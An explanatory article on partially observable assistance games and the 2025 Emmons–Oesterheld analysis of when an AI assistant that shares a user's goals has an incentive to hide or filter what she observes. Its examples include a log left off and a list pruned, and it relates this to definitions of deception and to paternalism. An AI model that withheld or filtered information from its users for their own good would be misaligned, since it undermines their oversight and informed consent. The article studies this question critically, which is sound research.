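# Partially observable assistance games and the assistant's incentive to interfere with what the human sees

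## Assistance games in which the human also lacks information

A partially observable assistance game (POAG) is a mathematical model of a person and an AI assistant who want the same outcome. Only the person knows what that outcome is, and neither sees the whole situation. AI alignment researchers use the model to ask whether an assistant with no aims of its own could still have reason to hide things from the person it is helping.

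*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. An assistant is working on a remote machine where the user wants to run an experiment that needs CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. Installing CUDA works half the time. The user cannot inspect the machine and can see only its log, which is off by default. The assistant can install CUDA with logging off, which shows her nothing, or turn logging on first, so that she sees whether the installation succeeded or failed. She then decides whether to run the experiment. Running it gives a reward of 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it is not, and not running it gives 0.

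If the log is empty, running the experiment is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (−2) = −½ on average, so she does better not to run it, and they earn nothing. If the log works, she runs the experiment only after a success, and they earn ½ on average. An assistant that shares her goals therefore switches logging on, which reveals its errors, but not every game of this kind has such a good outcome.

### When only the assistant lacks information

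An assistance game has two players, the human (H) and the assistant (A), who receive the same reward. Only the human knows the reward function, so the assistant has to infer it from what she does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the idea its standard form, known as CIRL. Inverse reinforcement learning is an older technique that infers a person's goals from their actions and treats them as acting alone. An earlier assistance model by Fern and colleagues (2014) likewise treated the human as part of the environment. CIRL makes her a player, which gives her a reason to teach the assistant the reward function.

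In a CIRL game, both players see the current state of the world and each other's actions at every step. Only the reward parameter θ, a number or list of numbers that determines what the human values, is hidden from the assistant. The human sees θ at the start, while the assistant knows only how likely each possible θ is.

An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows why the human might teach the assistant her preferences. The two make paperclips, each worth θ to her, and staples, each worth 1 − θ. She goes first and makes two items; the assistant then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But suppose the assistant starts with every θ equally likely and assumes she chooses as if she were alone. If she makes two paperclips,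 it will conclude that θ lies between ½ and 1 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, it will conclude that she is indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.04 on her own items but gains her 3.2 on the assistant's. It is her better choice for any θ between about 0.446 and 0.554.

Even in the fully observed game, actions both change the world and carry information. In CIRL, only the human has private information, because the assistant observes nothing that she does not.

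### The partially observable game

A POAG drops the assumption that the players see the state. Emmons and colleagues define it as a tuple, a list of the parts that one must specify to have a game:

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴬ}, T, {Θ, R}, {Ωᴴ, Ωᴬ}, O, P₀, γ⟩

The log example fixes the rewards, so θ plays no role in it. θ would matter if the assistant were unsure how large a penalty a failed run carries for this user. The penalty might be 2 for most people but only ½ for someone with spare machine time.

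| Part | Meaning | In the log case |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | Whether the machine has CUDA, and whose move it is |
| Aᴴ, Aᴬ | The actions open to the human and to the assistant | Hers: run the experiment or leave it. The assistant's: install with logging off, or switch logging on and install |
| T | The odds of each next state, given the present state and both actions | The installation works with probability ½, whether or not logging is on |
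| Θ, R | The possible values of θ, and the shared reward as a function of state, actions and θ | θ is the cost of a failed run; a successful run earns 1 and no run earns 0 |
| Ωᴴ, Ωᴬ | What each player can observe | Hers: an empty log, a success message or a failure message. The assistant's: whatever it can read on the machine, such as the installer's exit code |
| O | The joint odds of the two observations, given the new state and both actions | With logging on, the message matches the outcome; with logging off, the log is empty |
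| P₀ | The odds of each starting state and value of θ | No CUDA yet, and some spread of opinion about the cost of failure |
| γ | The discount, from 0 to 1: how much later rewards count | 1, since the game ends after two moves |

Most of this list is already in CIRL. The new parts are the two observation sets and O, and O matters most. O(oᴴ, oᴬ | s′, aᴴ, aᴬ) is the probability that the human observes oᴴ and the assistant observes oᴬ when the world has moved to state s′ after actions aᴴ and aᴬ. Because O depends on the assistant's action as well as the new state, two ways of installing CUDA can have the same effect on the machine but show the human different things. This lets the assistant interfere with her observations. O is a joint distribution because the two observations may be correlated. When the assistant reads the exit code, it learns whether the installation worked, but the human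 finds out only if logging is on.

CIRL is the special case in which both players observe the state through O. A POAG also allows any order of play. The assistant moves first in the log case, but the human could move first, or both could move at once. Either player can keep receiving private information throughout the game.

Shah and colleagues included partial observability in their definition of an assistance game in 2020 but did not study its consequences. Emmons, Oesterheld, Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell did so in the paper that contains the log example, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. In a companion work, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues study how partial observability affects when an assistant should let a human switch it off. They remark that nearly all earlier analysis of that question assumed a fully informed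 human.

Much recent work on assistance games still assumes that the human can see the state. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who must learn to cooperate by playing the same game repeatedly. The human sees the hidden state in each round, while the assistant sees only her actions. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a robot helps a person build a shape out of blocks that are in plain view, and only the robot is unsure of the goal. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) is an exception. Its robot senses that a shelf bracket is giving way, which its supervisor on the warehouse floor cannot know. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) also limits what the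 human knows, but there she does not know her own reward function and learns it by trying things out. In a POAG, she knows what she wants but may not know the state of the world.

### Policies, best responses and optimal pairs

A policy is a rule that gives a player's next action, or the odds of each action, from everything that player has observed and done so far. The human's policy can also depend on θ. Any pair of policies has a value, the expected total of discounted rewards:

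E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴬ; θ) ]

A best response is a policy that maximizes this value while the other player's policy stays fixed. An optimal policy pair maximizes it over all pairs of policies. Each policy in an optimal pair is a best response to the other, since otherwise one player could switch and raise the value. But two policies can be best responses to each other without being an optimal pair, as in the log case. If the user never runs the experiment, whatever the log shows, then logging can't raise the value, so leaving it off is a best response. If the assistant always leaves logging off, then never running the experiment is a best response for the user. This pair of policies has value 0, although another pair has value ½.

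Results about optimal pairs assume that the human and the assistant use whatever policies work best together. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe such a pair as the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ, which may include using private codes that no actual user would think of. Results about the assistant's best response instead take the human's behavior as given, including her habits and mistakes, and describe what the assistant should do in response. An assistant might have good reason to hide something from a human who doesn't play her half of an optimal pair, even if it would have no need to hide anything from one who does.

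There is often more than one optimal pair, because the players can settle on different ways of signalling to each other. So even if the assistant hides nothing in one optimal pair, it may hide a good deal in others.

### A human who makes mistakes

For a human who does not always choose well, the usual model is Boltzmann rationality, which Emmons and colleagues trace to the choice theories of Duncan Luce (1959) and Daniel McFadden (1973). She picks better options more often, with odds that grow exponentially with their value:

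P(a) = exp(β Q(a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(b))

Q(a) is her expected reward from taking action a, given everything she has observed, and the sum runs over every action b available to her. The parameter β > 0 sets how reliably she chooses the best action, from choosing at random as β approaches zero to almost always choosing the best one as β grows.

With only two options, whose values differ by Δ, the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)) that she picks the better one. Suppose the user in the log case has β = 1 and a failure gives a reward of −2. After a success message, the gap is 1 and she rightly runs the experiment about 73% of the time. After a failure message, the gap is 2 and she rightly leaves it alone about 88% of the time. With an empty log, the gap is ½ and she makes the better choice, leaving it alone, only 62% of the time. Even with this unreliable user, the log raises the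 pair's average reward from about −0.19 to about 0.25.

In this model, the human can have entirely correct beliefs and still choose wrongly. She makes more errors when her options seem close in value than when one seems clearly better. An assistant that controls what she sees therefore has some control over how close they seem.

### Learning from ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of training AI assistants. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an early form of it. The system produces stretches of behaviour, people compare pairs of them and pick the one they prefer, and a learning algorithm fits a reward function to those preferences. The system then trains to score well on the fitted function, and the process repeats. Emmons and colleagues write this as a POAG in which the human observes two stretches of behaviour and has only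 one action, a binary choice between them.

In RLHF, the assistant maximises an estimate of the reward based on the human's judgements, so a log that hides a failure can raise its score. In an assistance game, it maximises the reward itself, and hiding a failed CUDA installation does not by itself raise that reward, because the machine still lacks CUDA. *AssistanceZero* (2025), a method for solving assistance games at larger scale, counts this as an advantage and holds that such games remove incentives for deception. That is a fair point about an assistant that would mislead a rater to get a better rating, a problem that Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse in *When Your AIs Deceive You* for raters who see only part of the work. It does not settle whether an assistant might keep something from the human because she will do better without seeing it.

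### How hard these games are to solve

A POAG is a two-player decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, the general model of a team whose members share a reward, observe different things and act separately. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first appeared in 2000) proves that solving a Dec-POMDP over a finite number of steps is NEXP-complete, even for two players. NEXP-complete problems are the hardest in NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm exists for them, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent grows exponentially.

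The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a team game. The puzzle is to decide whether an enormous grid can be covered with tiles of given types so that all neighbours match. In the game, each player sees only its own randomly chosen square and names a tile for it. The team loses a point if the two tiles could not belong to the same correct tiling. The players can be sure of losing nothing only if their two policies amount to a correct tiling of the whole grid. Neither player can choose a tile by considering only its own square, because the tile has to fit the other player's answer for any square the other might see.

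If the players can tell each other everything without reducing their reward, most of this difficulty goes away. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) proves that sharing every observation is then optimal. A team that shares everything can do at least as well as one whose members withhold information or lie, since each member can work out what it would have done had it known less, and do that. The team then acts like a single decision-maker that receives every member's observations, and its problem becomes PSPACE-complete, like that of one agent with a partial view. Known exact methods for such problems take exponential time, which is still bad but much better than without communication. In a POAG, the human would have to share θ along with her observations. The result depends on communication carrying no penalty, and the general problem, in which messages may reduce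 the team's reward, is NEXP-complete again.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that CIRL reduces to a single-agent problem whose hidden state is just the world state and θ, because θ is the only private information. The size of that problem's action set was exponential in the number of possible θ values until Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method requires the human to have full information, which she lacks in a POAG. In the general game, the hidden state has to include everything each player has seen so far.

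The problem is hard even when the human is fully informed. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient learning algorithms whose total reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

These are all worst-case results, and small games such as the log example can be solved with a few lines of arithmetic. Still, they limit what we can conclude from theorems about optimal play. If the assistant hides something in every optimal pair of policies for some game, then shared goals do not rule out hiding. That does not make it likely that a trained assistant, which at best approximates an optimal policy, will hide anything. Similarly, a proof that some optimal pair hides nothing does not guarantee that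 training will find that pair. It is even less safe to assume that the human will follow their half of an optimal pair. Engineers can spend more computing time on the assistant's policy, but a person reading a log will not solve a Dec-POMDP to decide what an empty log means.

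## What counts as interfering with what the human sees

An empty log holds less information than a full one, but other cases are harder to rank, such as when an assistant blurs a reading, drops items from a list, or doesn't take an action that would have shown the human a fact. Proving anything about when an assistant hides things requires an exact test of whether one signal is less informative than another. Emmons and colleagues use a test that the statistician David Blackwell developed in the early 1950s.

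### Ranking two signals

Suppose a user wants to run a heavy computing job in a server room that is equally likely to be cool or hot. As in the log case, running the job earns 1 if the room is cool and −2 if it is hot, and not running it earns 0. She cannot enter the room, but a display connected to a thermometer shows "cool" or "hot" and is right 80% of the time in either state. When it shows "cool", running the job is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4. It shows "cool" half the time, so she earns 0.2 on average. Without the thermometer she would never run the job and would earn nothing.

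Now put a scrambler between the thermometer and the display. It flips one reading in three at random, with no access to the room itself. The display is then right with probability

0.8 × ⅔ + 0.2 × ⅓ = 0.6

and after a "cool" reading, running the job is worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. She leaves it alone, and the thermometer has become worthless to her.

This kind of rewriting is a garbling. One signal is at most as informative as another if some random function F, applied to the second signal, reproduces the first in every state of the world. The same F has to work in every state because the person applying it may not know the state. If F could depend on the state, any signal would count as a garbling of any other. For example, a perfect thermometer reading would count as a garbling of a blank screen, because F could ignore the screen and output the room's actual temperature.

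Nobody can reverse the scrambling. The scrambled display shows "cool" 60% of the time in a cool room and 40% of the time in a hot one, a gap of 20 percentage points. Someone who rewrites the display without looking at the room cannot widen that gap, so they cannot restore the original thermometer's gap of 60 points. The original is therefore strictly more informative.

Blackwell's theorem explains why this is a good test. According to QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, which also uses an 80% and a 60% signal, one signal is a garbling of another exactly when every decision maker who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule can do at least as well with the other, whatever her options, rewards and starting beliefs. One direction is easy to see, because someone with the good thermometer can flip one reading in three herself and then do whatever she would have done with the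 scrambled one. The converse takes a longer geometric argument. The theorem is useful for assistance games because it lets us call a signal worse without knowing what the human wants, which the assistant doesn't know either.

This generality leaves many pairs of signals unranked, as *Weighted Garbling* (2024) points out before proposing a looser order. For example, one alarm might always ring when the room is hot but also ring half the time when it is cool, while another never rings when the room is cool but misses half the hot rooms. Silence from the first proves that the room is cool, and a ring from the second proves that it is hot. Neither alarm can provide the other's proof, so neither is a garbling of the other. An assistant that replaced one alarm with the other would not have made the signal less informative in Blackwell's sense, even if the user badly needed the original.

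### Interference by an action

Under the action-level definition, an assistant's action interferes with observations if another available action has the same effect on the state and the same immediate reward, but gives the human a strictly more informative signal, whatever she does. A policy interferes at the action level if it ever assigns positive probability to an interfering action.

Installing CUDA with logging off fits this definition, because switching logging on would change only what the user sees. The definition has no notion of a default, so it doesn't matter that logging was off to begin with. Failing to inform the human counts as much as taking information away from her.

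The requirement of equal effects excludes genuine trade-offs. If logging made the installation fail more often, it would be odd to call it interference when an assistant left logging off, because the assistant would be weighing a better-informed user against a working machine. But the requirement is strict. If the pair lost even a thousandth of a point by switching logging on, leaving it off would no longer count as interference, although they would still lose almost half a point on average by leaving it off.

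### Interference by a policy

Suppose the assistant has a second sensor in the server room, which is always right and which the user cannot read. The assistant cannot send her messages. It can only leave the display alone or blank it. It blanks the display whenever the thermometer reads "cool" but the room is hot, which happens one time in ten.

Each blanking on its own interferes, because anyone can turn a reading into a blank by discarding it. If the user knows only that the display goes blank about one time in ten, she has to treat it as randomly faulty, and it is worth 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 to her. If she knows the rule, a blank means that the room is hot, and every "cool" she sees is true. She sees "cool" 40% of the time and earns 1 each time, so the filtered display is worth 0.4, twice as much as the untouched one. She can also recover the original readings by replacing every blank with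 "cool".

The policy-level definition accounts for this by considering the assistant's whole rule for a time step, including how its actions depend on what it has observed. A rule interferes if another rule would have the same effects on the state and immediate reward but leave a human who knew the rule in use strictly better informed. The filter does not interfere in this sense, because the display can show only "cool", "hot" or a blank, and the filter already gives each its own meaning. No other rule could convey all of that information and more. Emmons and colleagues make the same point with an assistant that removes incompatible software versions from a list.

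Leaving the display alone, however, does interfere at the policy level, because the filter would have had the same effects and left the user better informed. Emmons and colleagues give a more physical example of interference by inaction. An assistant knows that a door is locked, but the human does not. If the assistant visibly tries to open the door, nothing in the world changes, but the human learns that it is locked. Not trying the door is therefore interference at the policy level.

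The action-level definition misses this case because trying a door and not trying it are actions with different effects, since trying an unlocked door would open it. The effects are the same only under a rule of trying doors the assistant already knows are locked.

Read strictly, the policy-level definition can count an assistant as interfering for not making a gesture that would have informed the human without taking any time or effort. In practice, almost any gesture takes some, and once the reward accounts for that, leaving the gesture out no longer counts as interfering.

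### Where the definitions go wrong

Emmons and colleagues admit several faults in their definitions, including that they ignore what the human already knows. If she has seen which version of Linux a machine runs, and the version cannot change, hiding it from her a second time may still count as interference. The definitions can also miss real interference, which seems more serious. Suppose she is about to learn something new and useful, and the assistant shows her the Linux version again instead, when it cannot show both. This does not count as interference, because nobody could produce the Linux version by garbling the new fact, so the definitions rank neither signal above the other even though one is useless to her.

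The definitions also do not account for mixtures of actions. An action might have the same effect on the world as tossing a coin to choose between two others, but show the human less than choosing that way would. It may still not count as interference if neither of the two others has that effect on its own.

Moves that the human would never make can also affect whether an action counts as interference, because the better action has to be more informative whatever she does. For example, the user in the log case might have the option of shutting her eyes during the installation. If she did, she would see nothing whether logging was on or off. Read literally, the action-level definition no longer counts leaving logging off as interference once she has this option, even if she would never use it.

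The paper treats these faults as minor because they do not affect its main results, which is reasonable for the theorems. But anyone wanting to measure interference by a working assistant would have to fix them first, since real users already know a lot and can always look away.

### When the human knows the assistant's policy

Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because the human's beliefs can still be calibrated when it happens. Calibrated means, for example, that things she gives a 60% chance of being true turn out to be true 60% of the time. They prove that a human who knows the game and the assistant's fixed policy can form calibrated beliefs about the state from what she has observed.

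The proof treats the assistant as part of the environment. It enlarges the state to record the whole history of the world, everything the assistant has observed, and the assistant's latest action. The human then faces a single-agent problem in which she observes only part of the state, and the standard rules of inference give her the right probabilities. The argument doesn't depend on which actions the assistant takes, so it holds even if the assistant interferes. A second result covers an assistant that changes its policy between rounds, as long as the human knows its first policy and its rule for updating.

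A user who knows about the scrambler therefore correctly gives "cool" a 60% chance of being true. She is less certain than she would have been without the scrambler, so she leaves the job alone. A user who doesn't know about the scrambler gives "cool" an 80% chance and runs the job. She loses 0.1 on average and would have done better with no thermometer.

The table compares the average reward of a user who knows what the assistant does to the display with that of a user who takes the display at face value.

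| What the assistant does | She knows | She takes the display at face value | Interference at the action level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the display alone | 0.20 | 0.20 | No |
| Switches on the scrambler, which flips one reading in three | 0 | −0.10 | Yes |
| Flips every reading | 0.20 | −0.70 | No |
| Blanks one reading in ten at random | 0.18 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Blanks "cool" whenever the room is hot | 0.40 | 0.40 | Yes |

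Flipping every reading does the most damage to a trusting user, but it is not interference at the action level. It loses no information, because a user who knows about it can flip the readings back. Other reversible distortions also lose no information, such as a gauge that exaggerates every tilt by a fixed factor. QuantEcon calls two signals informationally equivalent when they lead to the same distribution of beliefs, and a Bayesian decision maker then does equally well with either. Both definitions of interference are based on what someone could learn by reading the signal correctly, so they leave out the harm to someone who misreads it.

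The human can be unsure of the assistant's policy as long as her prior is calibrated, meaning that the probability she gives each possible policy matches how often it occurs. Suppose she thinks the scrambler is equally likely to be on or off. She then gives "cool" a 70% chance of being true and runs the job, expecting to earn 0.1. Her expectation is right if the scrambler is on in half of such rooms. If it is on in all of them, she loses an average of 0.2 per run.

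*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) models a listener who makes this kind of error. The listener assumes that each stated fact is true with probability 1 − ε and updates on that assumption, whatever the speaker's real policy is. The listener's beliefs are calibrated only if the speaker happens to be that truthful. Someone using an AI assistant today is probably closer to this position, since even the assistant's developers could not write out its policy as a rule that the user could check.

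Emmons and colleagues say that a human observes naively if her policy is a best response to some assistant that does not interfere at the action level. She takes the display at face value, so if a thermometer reads 37 degrees, she acts as though the temperature is 37 degrees and does not look for a message in the number. Observing naively is not always a handicap. The filter is worth 0.4 even to a user who has never heard of it, because it has removed every false "cool" and she runs the job only when she sees "cool".

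A human acts naively if, whenever her choice cannot affect the state, she picks the option with the most immediate reward, even if another would give the assistant useful information. The person in the paperclip example does not act naively. Both conditions are based on the idea that people are unlikely to use consequential choices as a code.

### Interference and deception

Whether interference can also be deception depends on whether deception requires a false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives a traditional definition on which it does: to deceive someone is intentionally to cause her to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. An empty log does not give the user a false belief. But Chisholm and Feehan, in a 1977 paper that the entry discusses, also recognise "negative deception", which includes preventing someone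 from acquiring a true belief, for example by hiding the part of a newspaper that reports an earthquake. They also allow for deception by omission, which could cover the assistant that leaves the locked door untried. James Mahon, who wrote the entry, has argued that such cases only keep a person in the dark, since not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from believing that it is Riga. Emmons and colleagues' choice of words fits Mahon's view.

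Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They do not require the system to have literal beliefs or goals, since it is hard to say whether AI systems have any. An assistant that systematically gave a trusting user false beliefs for her own benefit would still be deceiving her, because her welfare is also an outcome other than the truth. Merely making a well-informed user less certain would not count as deception. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), counts only false beliefs that lead to "self-beneficial outcomes". That seems to exclude benevolent hiding, but the restriction is hard to apply in an assistance game, where whatever benefits one player benefits the other. The deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues describe in training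 on ratings involves a false belief, since the evaluator overestimates the result.

Ward and colleagues' 2023 definition of deception is harder to distinguish from interference. As restated in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023), one agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the proposition, and the deceiver does not believe it. An agent believes a proposition here if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true and would have acted differently had it observed it to be false.

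Their example is a war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. An opponent wants to attack only if the defender is weak. To avoid an attack, the defender stands its ground even when weak, and the opponent attacks only if it sees a retreat. When the defender is weak, the opponent acts as it would against a strong one, so by this definition it has a false belief and the defender has deceived it. Yet the two policies are best responses to each other. An opponent who knows the defender's policy correctly gives weakness a 10% chance, so an opponent with calibrated beliefs can still be deceived in this sense.

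The same could happen in the server room. Suppose an assistant always switches on the scrambler to stop the user running the job, and the user knows this. One day the room is cool, which the assistant knows from its second sensor. The user leaves the job alone, just as she would if she had seen that the room was hot. By Ward and colleagues' definition, the assistant has deceived her, although she was never certain that the room was hot. Emmons and colleagues' argument is sound for beliefs that come in degrees, but if acting on a wrong guess counts as having a false belief, some interference is deception even when the human knows the policy.

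The choice of definition also affects what one would train an assistant to avoid. An assistant that must not influence the human's decisions cannot usefully inform her. Sahbane and colleagues tried two ways of preventing deception in very small games. The first removed the signaller's ability to influence the other player's decision during training. This worked in the war game, but the signaller learned nothing in a second game, where it could earn reward only by influencing the other player's guess at a hidden number. The second method checked each candidate policy for deception and rejected those that failed, and it found the best honest policy in both games.

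### Hiding things for someone's own good

Even if interference is not deception, the human may have reason to object to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines a paternalistic act as one that interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, and only because the actor believes it will do her good. It lists withholding information that the person has a right to have as a clear case of such interference. *Internal and External Paternalism* likewise includes interference with freedom of information, following a 1978 paper by Buchanan. An assistant that shares the human's reward has no aim except her good, so it meets the condition about motive when it hides something from her.

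Kantians hold that an adult has the right to make her own decisions, including bad ones, and that managing them for her treats her as a means to her own good. Non-Kantians can also object, because if deciding things for herself is part of a person's good, an assistant that improves her results by hiding facts may leave her worse off overall.

Under the American Medical Association's ethics code, it is unacceptable for doctors to withhold information from patients without their knowledge or consent, even though doctors often know more than their patients and usually mean well. The exception is an emergency in which the patient cannot make an informed decision, and even then the doctor must pass the information on afterwards.

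One reply is that the reward in a POAG can depend on the assistant's actions, so a human who dislikes having things hidden from her can attach a penalty to hiding them. The assistant will then hide something only if the benefit is larger than the penalty. Hiding may then no longer count as interference, because hiding and showing give different immediate rewards. A Kantian would still object, since the assistant can still override her whenever the gain is big enough.

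A better reply starts from consent.

The AMA lets patients ask in advance not to receive certain information, and it lets doctors spread disclosure over time. Similarly, an assistant that blanks false readings at the user's request is not being paternalistic, because she has agreed to the filter. Leaving out information is not objectionable in itself, since an assistant that searches the web and returns a summary must omit most of what it read. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference.

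An influence can keep working after people are told about it. The encyclopedia's entry on paternalism cites a 2014 study of end-of-life care in which a default choice still swayed people after they learned that it was meant to. The entry also considers a possible test, under which hidden influence limits a person's autonomy if, on learning of it, she would reject it and it would stop working. The filter passes this test because a user who learns the rule does at least as well as before. A display that showed false "hot" readings to frighten her away from a risky job would probably fail it, even if the outcome were good.

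But a person can know about a policy without agreeing to it. For example, a patient who knows that her doctor holds back bad news can have calibrated beliefs about her health and still have good reason to complain.

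## Proofs about a human who responds optimally

An assistant that shares the user's goals and knows nothing that she doesn't never has to hide anything from her to get the best result. Emmons and colleagues prove this in Theorem 4.2 and illustrate it with the log case. The pair's average payoff is ½ with the log and zero without it, so the assistant switches logging on.

### When the assistant knows nothing extra

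The theorem covers any partially observable assistance game in which the assistant has no private information, meaning that the human could work out everything the assistant observes from her own observations. It guarantees that at least one optimal policy pair for such a game has an assistant that never takes an interfering action and a human who observes naively. The human may have any amount of private information. An assistant that reads the installer's exit code has information the user lacks while the log is off, but the game ends before the assistant could use it, so we can leave the exit code out.

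The proof takes an optimal pair of policies and removes the interference without losing any reward. Because the players share a reward and forget nothing, some optimal pair involves no randomness, and the proof starts from one of these. If the assistant in that pair sometimes takes an interfering action, then by definition another action has the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but shows the human more. The proof replaces the interfering action with that one.

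The human now receives a more informative signal than the one her policy was designed for. She can apply the garbling F to this signal herself and follow her old policy on the result. The garbled signal has the same distribution in every state as the old signal, so she and the assistant earn the same expected reward as before.

She also has to know when to do this, which is why the theorem assumes that the assistant has no private information. The assistant's policy is deterministic and she can work out everything it has observed, so she can tell at which steps it would have interfered. If a third action would show her even more, we repeat the swap. The assistant has finitely many actions, so the swapping eventually ends. Her policy is then a best response to an assistant that does not interfere, which is what observing naively means.

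The garbling argument proves only that the user could do as well without the interference as with it. She need not actually scramble her thermometer readings, and she may do better by using them. In the log example, a user who ignores the log earns 0, as she would without one, but a user who reads it earns ½, so the pair with logging off was not optimal. When an optimal pair does contain interference of this kind, the hidden information would not have helped the user and the assistant do better.

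If the garbling is random, the human needs a memory to imitate it. Suppose the user of the server room has to book a time slot in the morning and start her job in the afternoon, and doing one without the other is useless. With a real scrambler, she would base both decisions on the same scrambled reading. If she instead flips the true reading herself with probability ⅓ in the morning, forgets the result, and repeats the process in the afternoon, her two decisions will disagree in 2 × ⅔ × ⅓ = 4/9 of cases.

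In the formal model, a policy can depend only on what a player has observed and done, and an imagined reading is neither. Emmons and colleagues deal with this through a lemma related to a 1953 result by the mathematician Harold Kuhn. For any policy that uses a private memory v, an ordinary policy exists that behaves in exactly the same way:

π̄(a | h) = Σᵥ P(v | h) π(a | v, h)

Here h is the player's history of observations and actions. The ordinary policy weights each possible memory by how likely it is given h. Suppose the user books a slot only after imagining "cool". If she booked one this morning, she can infer that she imagined "cool", so she starts the job.

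### A list the assistant can only shorten

The theorem fails once the assistant knows something that the human does not. In Emmons and colleagues' example, a user has typed a command that lists the versions of CUDA available to install. There are ten versions. The list shows her which are available, but only the assistant knows which are compatible with the other software on the machine. The assistant can remove entries from the list before she sees it but cannot add a note or send her a message. She then picks a version, earning 1 if it is both available and compatible and 0 otherwise.

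A smaller case has three versions, all available but only one compatible. If the assistant leaves the list alone, she has to guess and succeeds one time in three. If it removes one incompatible version, she succeeds half the time. If it removes both, she installs the only version listed and always succeeds.

The full game works the same way, except that the assistant does not know which versions are available. Suppose versions 1 and 2 are available and versions 2 and 3 are compatible. The assistant hides version 1 because it is incompatible, and version 3 is unavailable, so the user sees only version 2. Neither the assistant nor the user could have identified version 2 without the other. Emmons and colleagues make every combination with at least one usable version equally likely. Filtering the list therefore raises the user's success rate from about 53% (523,776 of the 989,527 combinations)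 to 100%.

Their Proposition 4.4 is the general result that in some games the assistant takes interfering actions in every optimal pair. The human in this example needs no secret code, since she takes the list at face value and installs something on it. She both observes and acts naively. Letting her send messages to the assistant would not help, because the assistant is the one with information to convey.

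The result depends on the assistant's limited set of actions. It can edit the list in 1,024 ways, and all but one of them hide at least one entry. An assistant that never interferes must therefore always leave the list unchanged, so the human learns nothing from what it does. To tell her anything, it must sometimes hide entries. If it could put a star next to the compatible versions, it would not need to hide the others.

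The proof of Theorem 4.2 fails here at the step where the human imitates the old signal. To imitate it from the full list, she would have to cross out the incompatible versions herself, and she doesn't know which ones they are.

In the three-version case, the pair could also use a code in which the assistant hides the compatible version and the user installs whichever one is missing. They would still earn 1, and the assistant would still be interfering. This code would fail in the ten-version game, because the user could not tell a hidden version from one that was never available.

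### Why a shorter list can be worth more

The example seems to conflict with a well-known theorem about single decision-makers. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes someone who maximizes expected reward worse off on average. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, states the result as an inequality:

Σ_E p(E) max_f E[u(f) | E] ≥ max_f E[u(f)]

The left side is her expected payoff if she learns which event E is true and then chooses the best action f. The right side is her expected payoff if she chooses now. In the log case, for example, the left side is ½ and the right side is 0. Leonard Savage had already given the intuitive reason, which is that a person is "free to ignore the observation" (quoted in Wheeler, *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*).

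The user choosing a version does better with one entry than with three, but this does not contradict the theorem, which compares a signal with a garbling of it, the same signal with some of its information lost. The filtered list is not a garbling of the full list, because producing it requires knowing which versions are compatible. The omissions therefore give her information that the full list does not contain. If the assistant instead removed two of the three versions at random, the result would be a garbling, and she would succeed one time in three, no more often than with the full list.

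Neth notes that the argument for Good's theorem does not work when one person decides whether someone else should learn more, as Good observed in 1974. The theorem also assumes that the person is certain she will revise her beliefs correctly. If someone at a racetrack does not trust herself to weigh a charming stranger's tip, it may be rational for her to bet before hearing it. Theorems about optimal pairs similarly assume that the human will play her half of the pair correctly.

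### Judging the assistant's whole policy

Emmons and colleagues remove the conflict by judging the assistant's whole rule rather than each action. Under this policy-level definition, the filter does not interfere, because a user who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions learns something from every gap in the list. They prove in Theorem 4.7 that every partially observable assistance game has some optimal pair of policies in which the assistant does not interfere at the policy level. They regard this result as extending the value-of-information theorem from one decision-maker to a cooperating team.

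The proof again swaps a less informative rule for a more informative one and has the human garble away the extra information. But a player can mix its actions in any proportions, so it has infinitely many policies. There might always be a more informative rule, in which case the swapping would never end.

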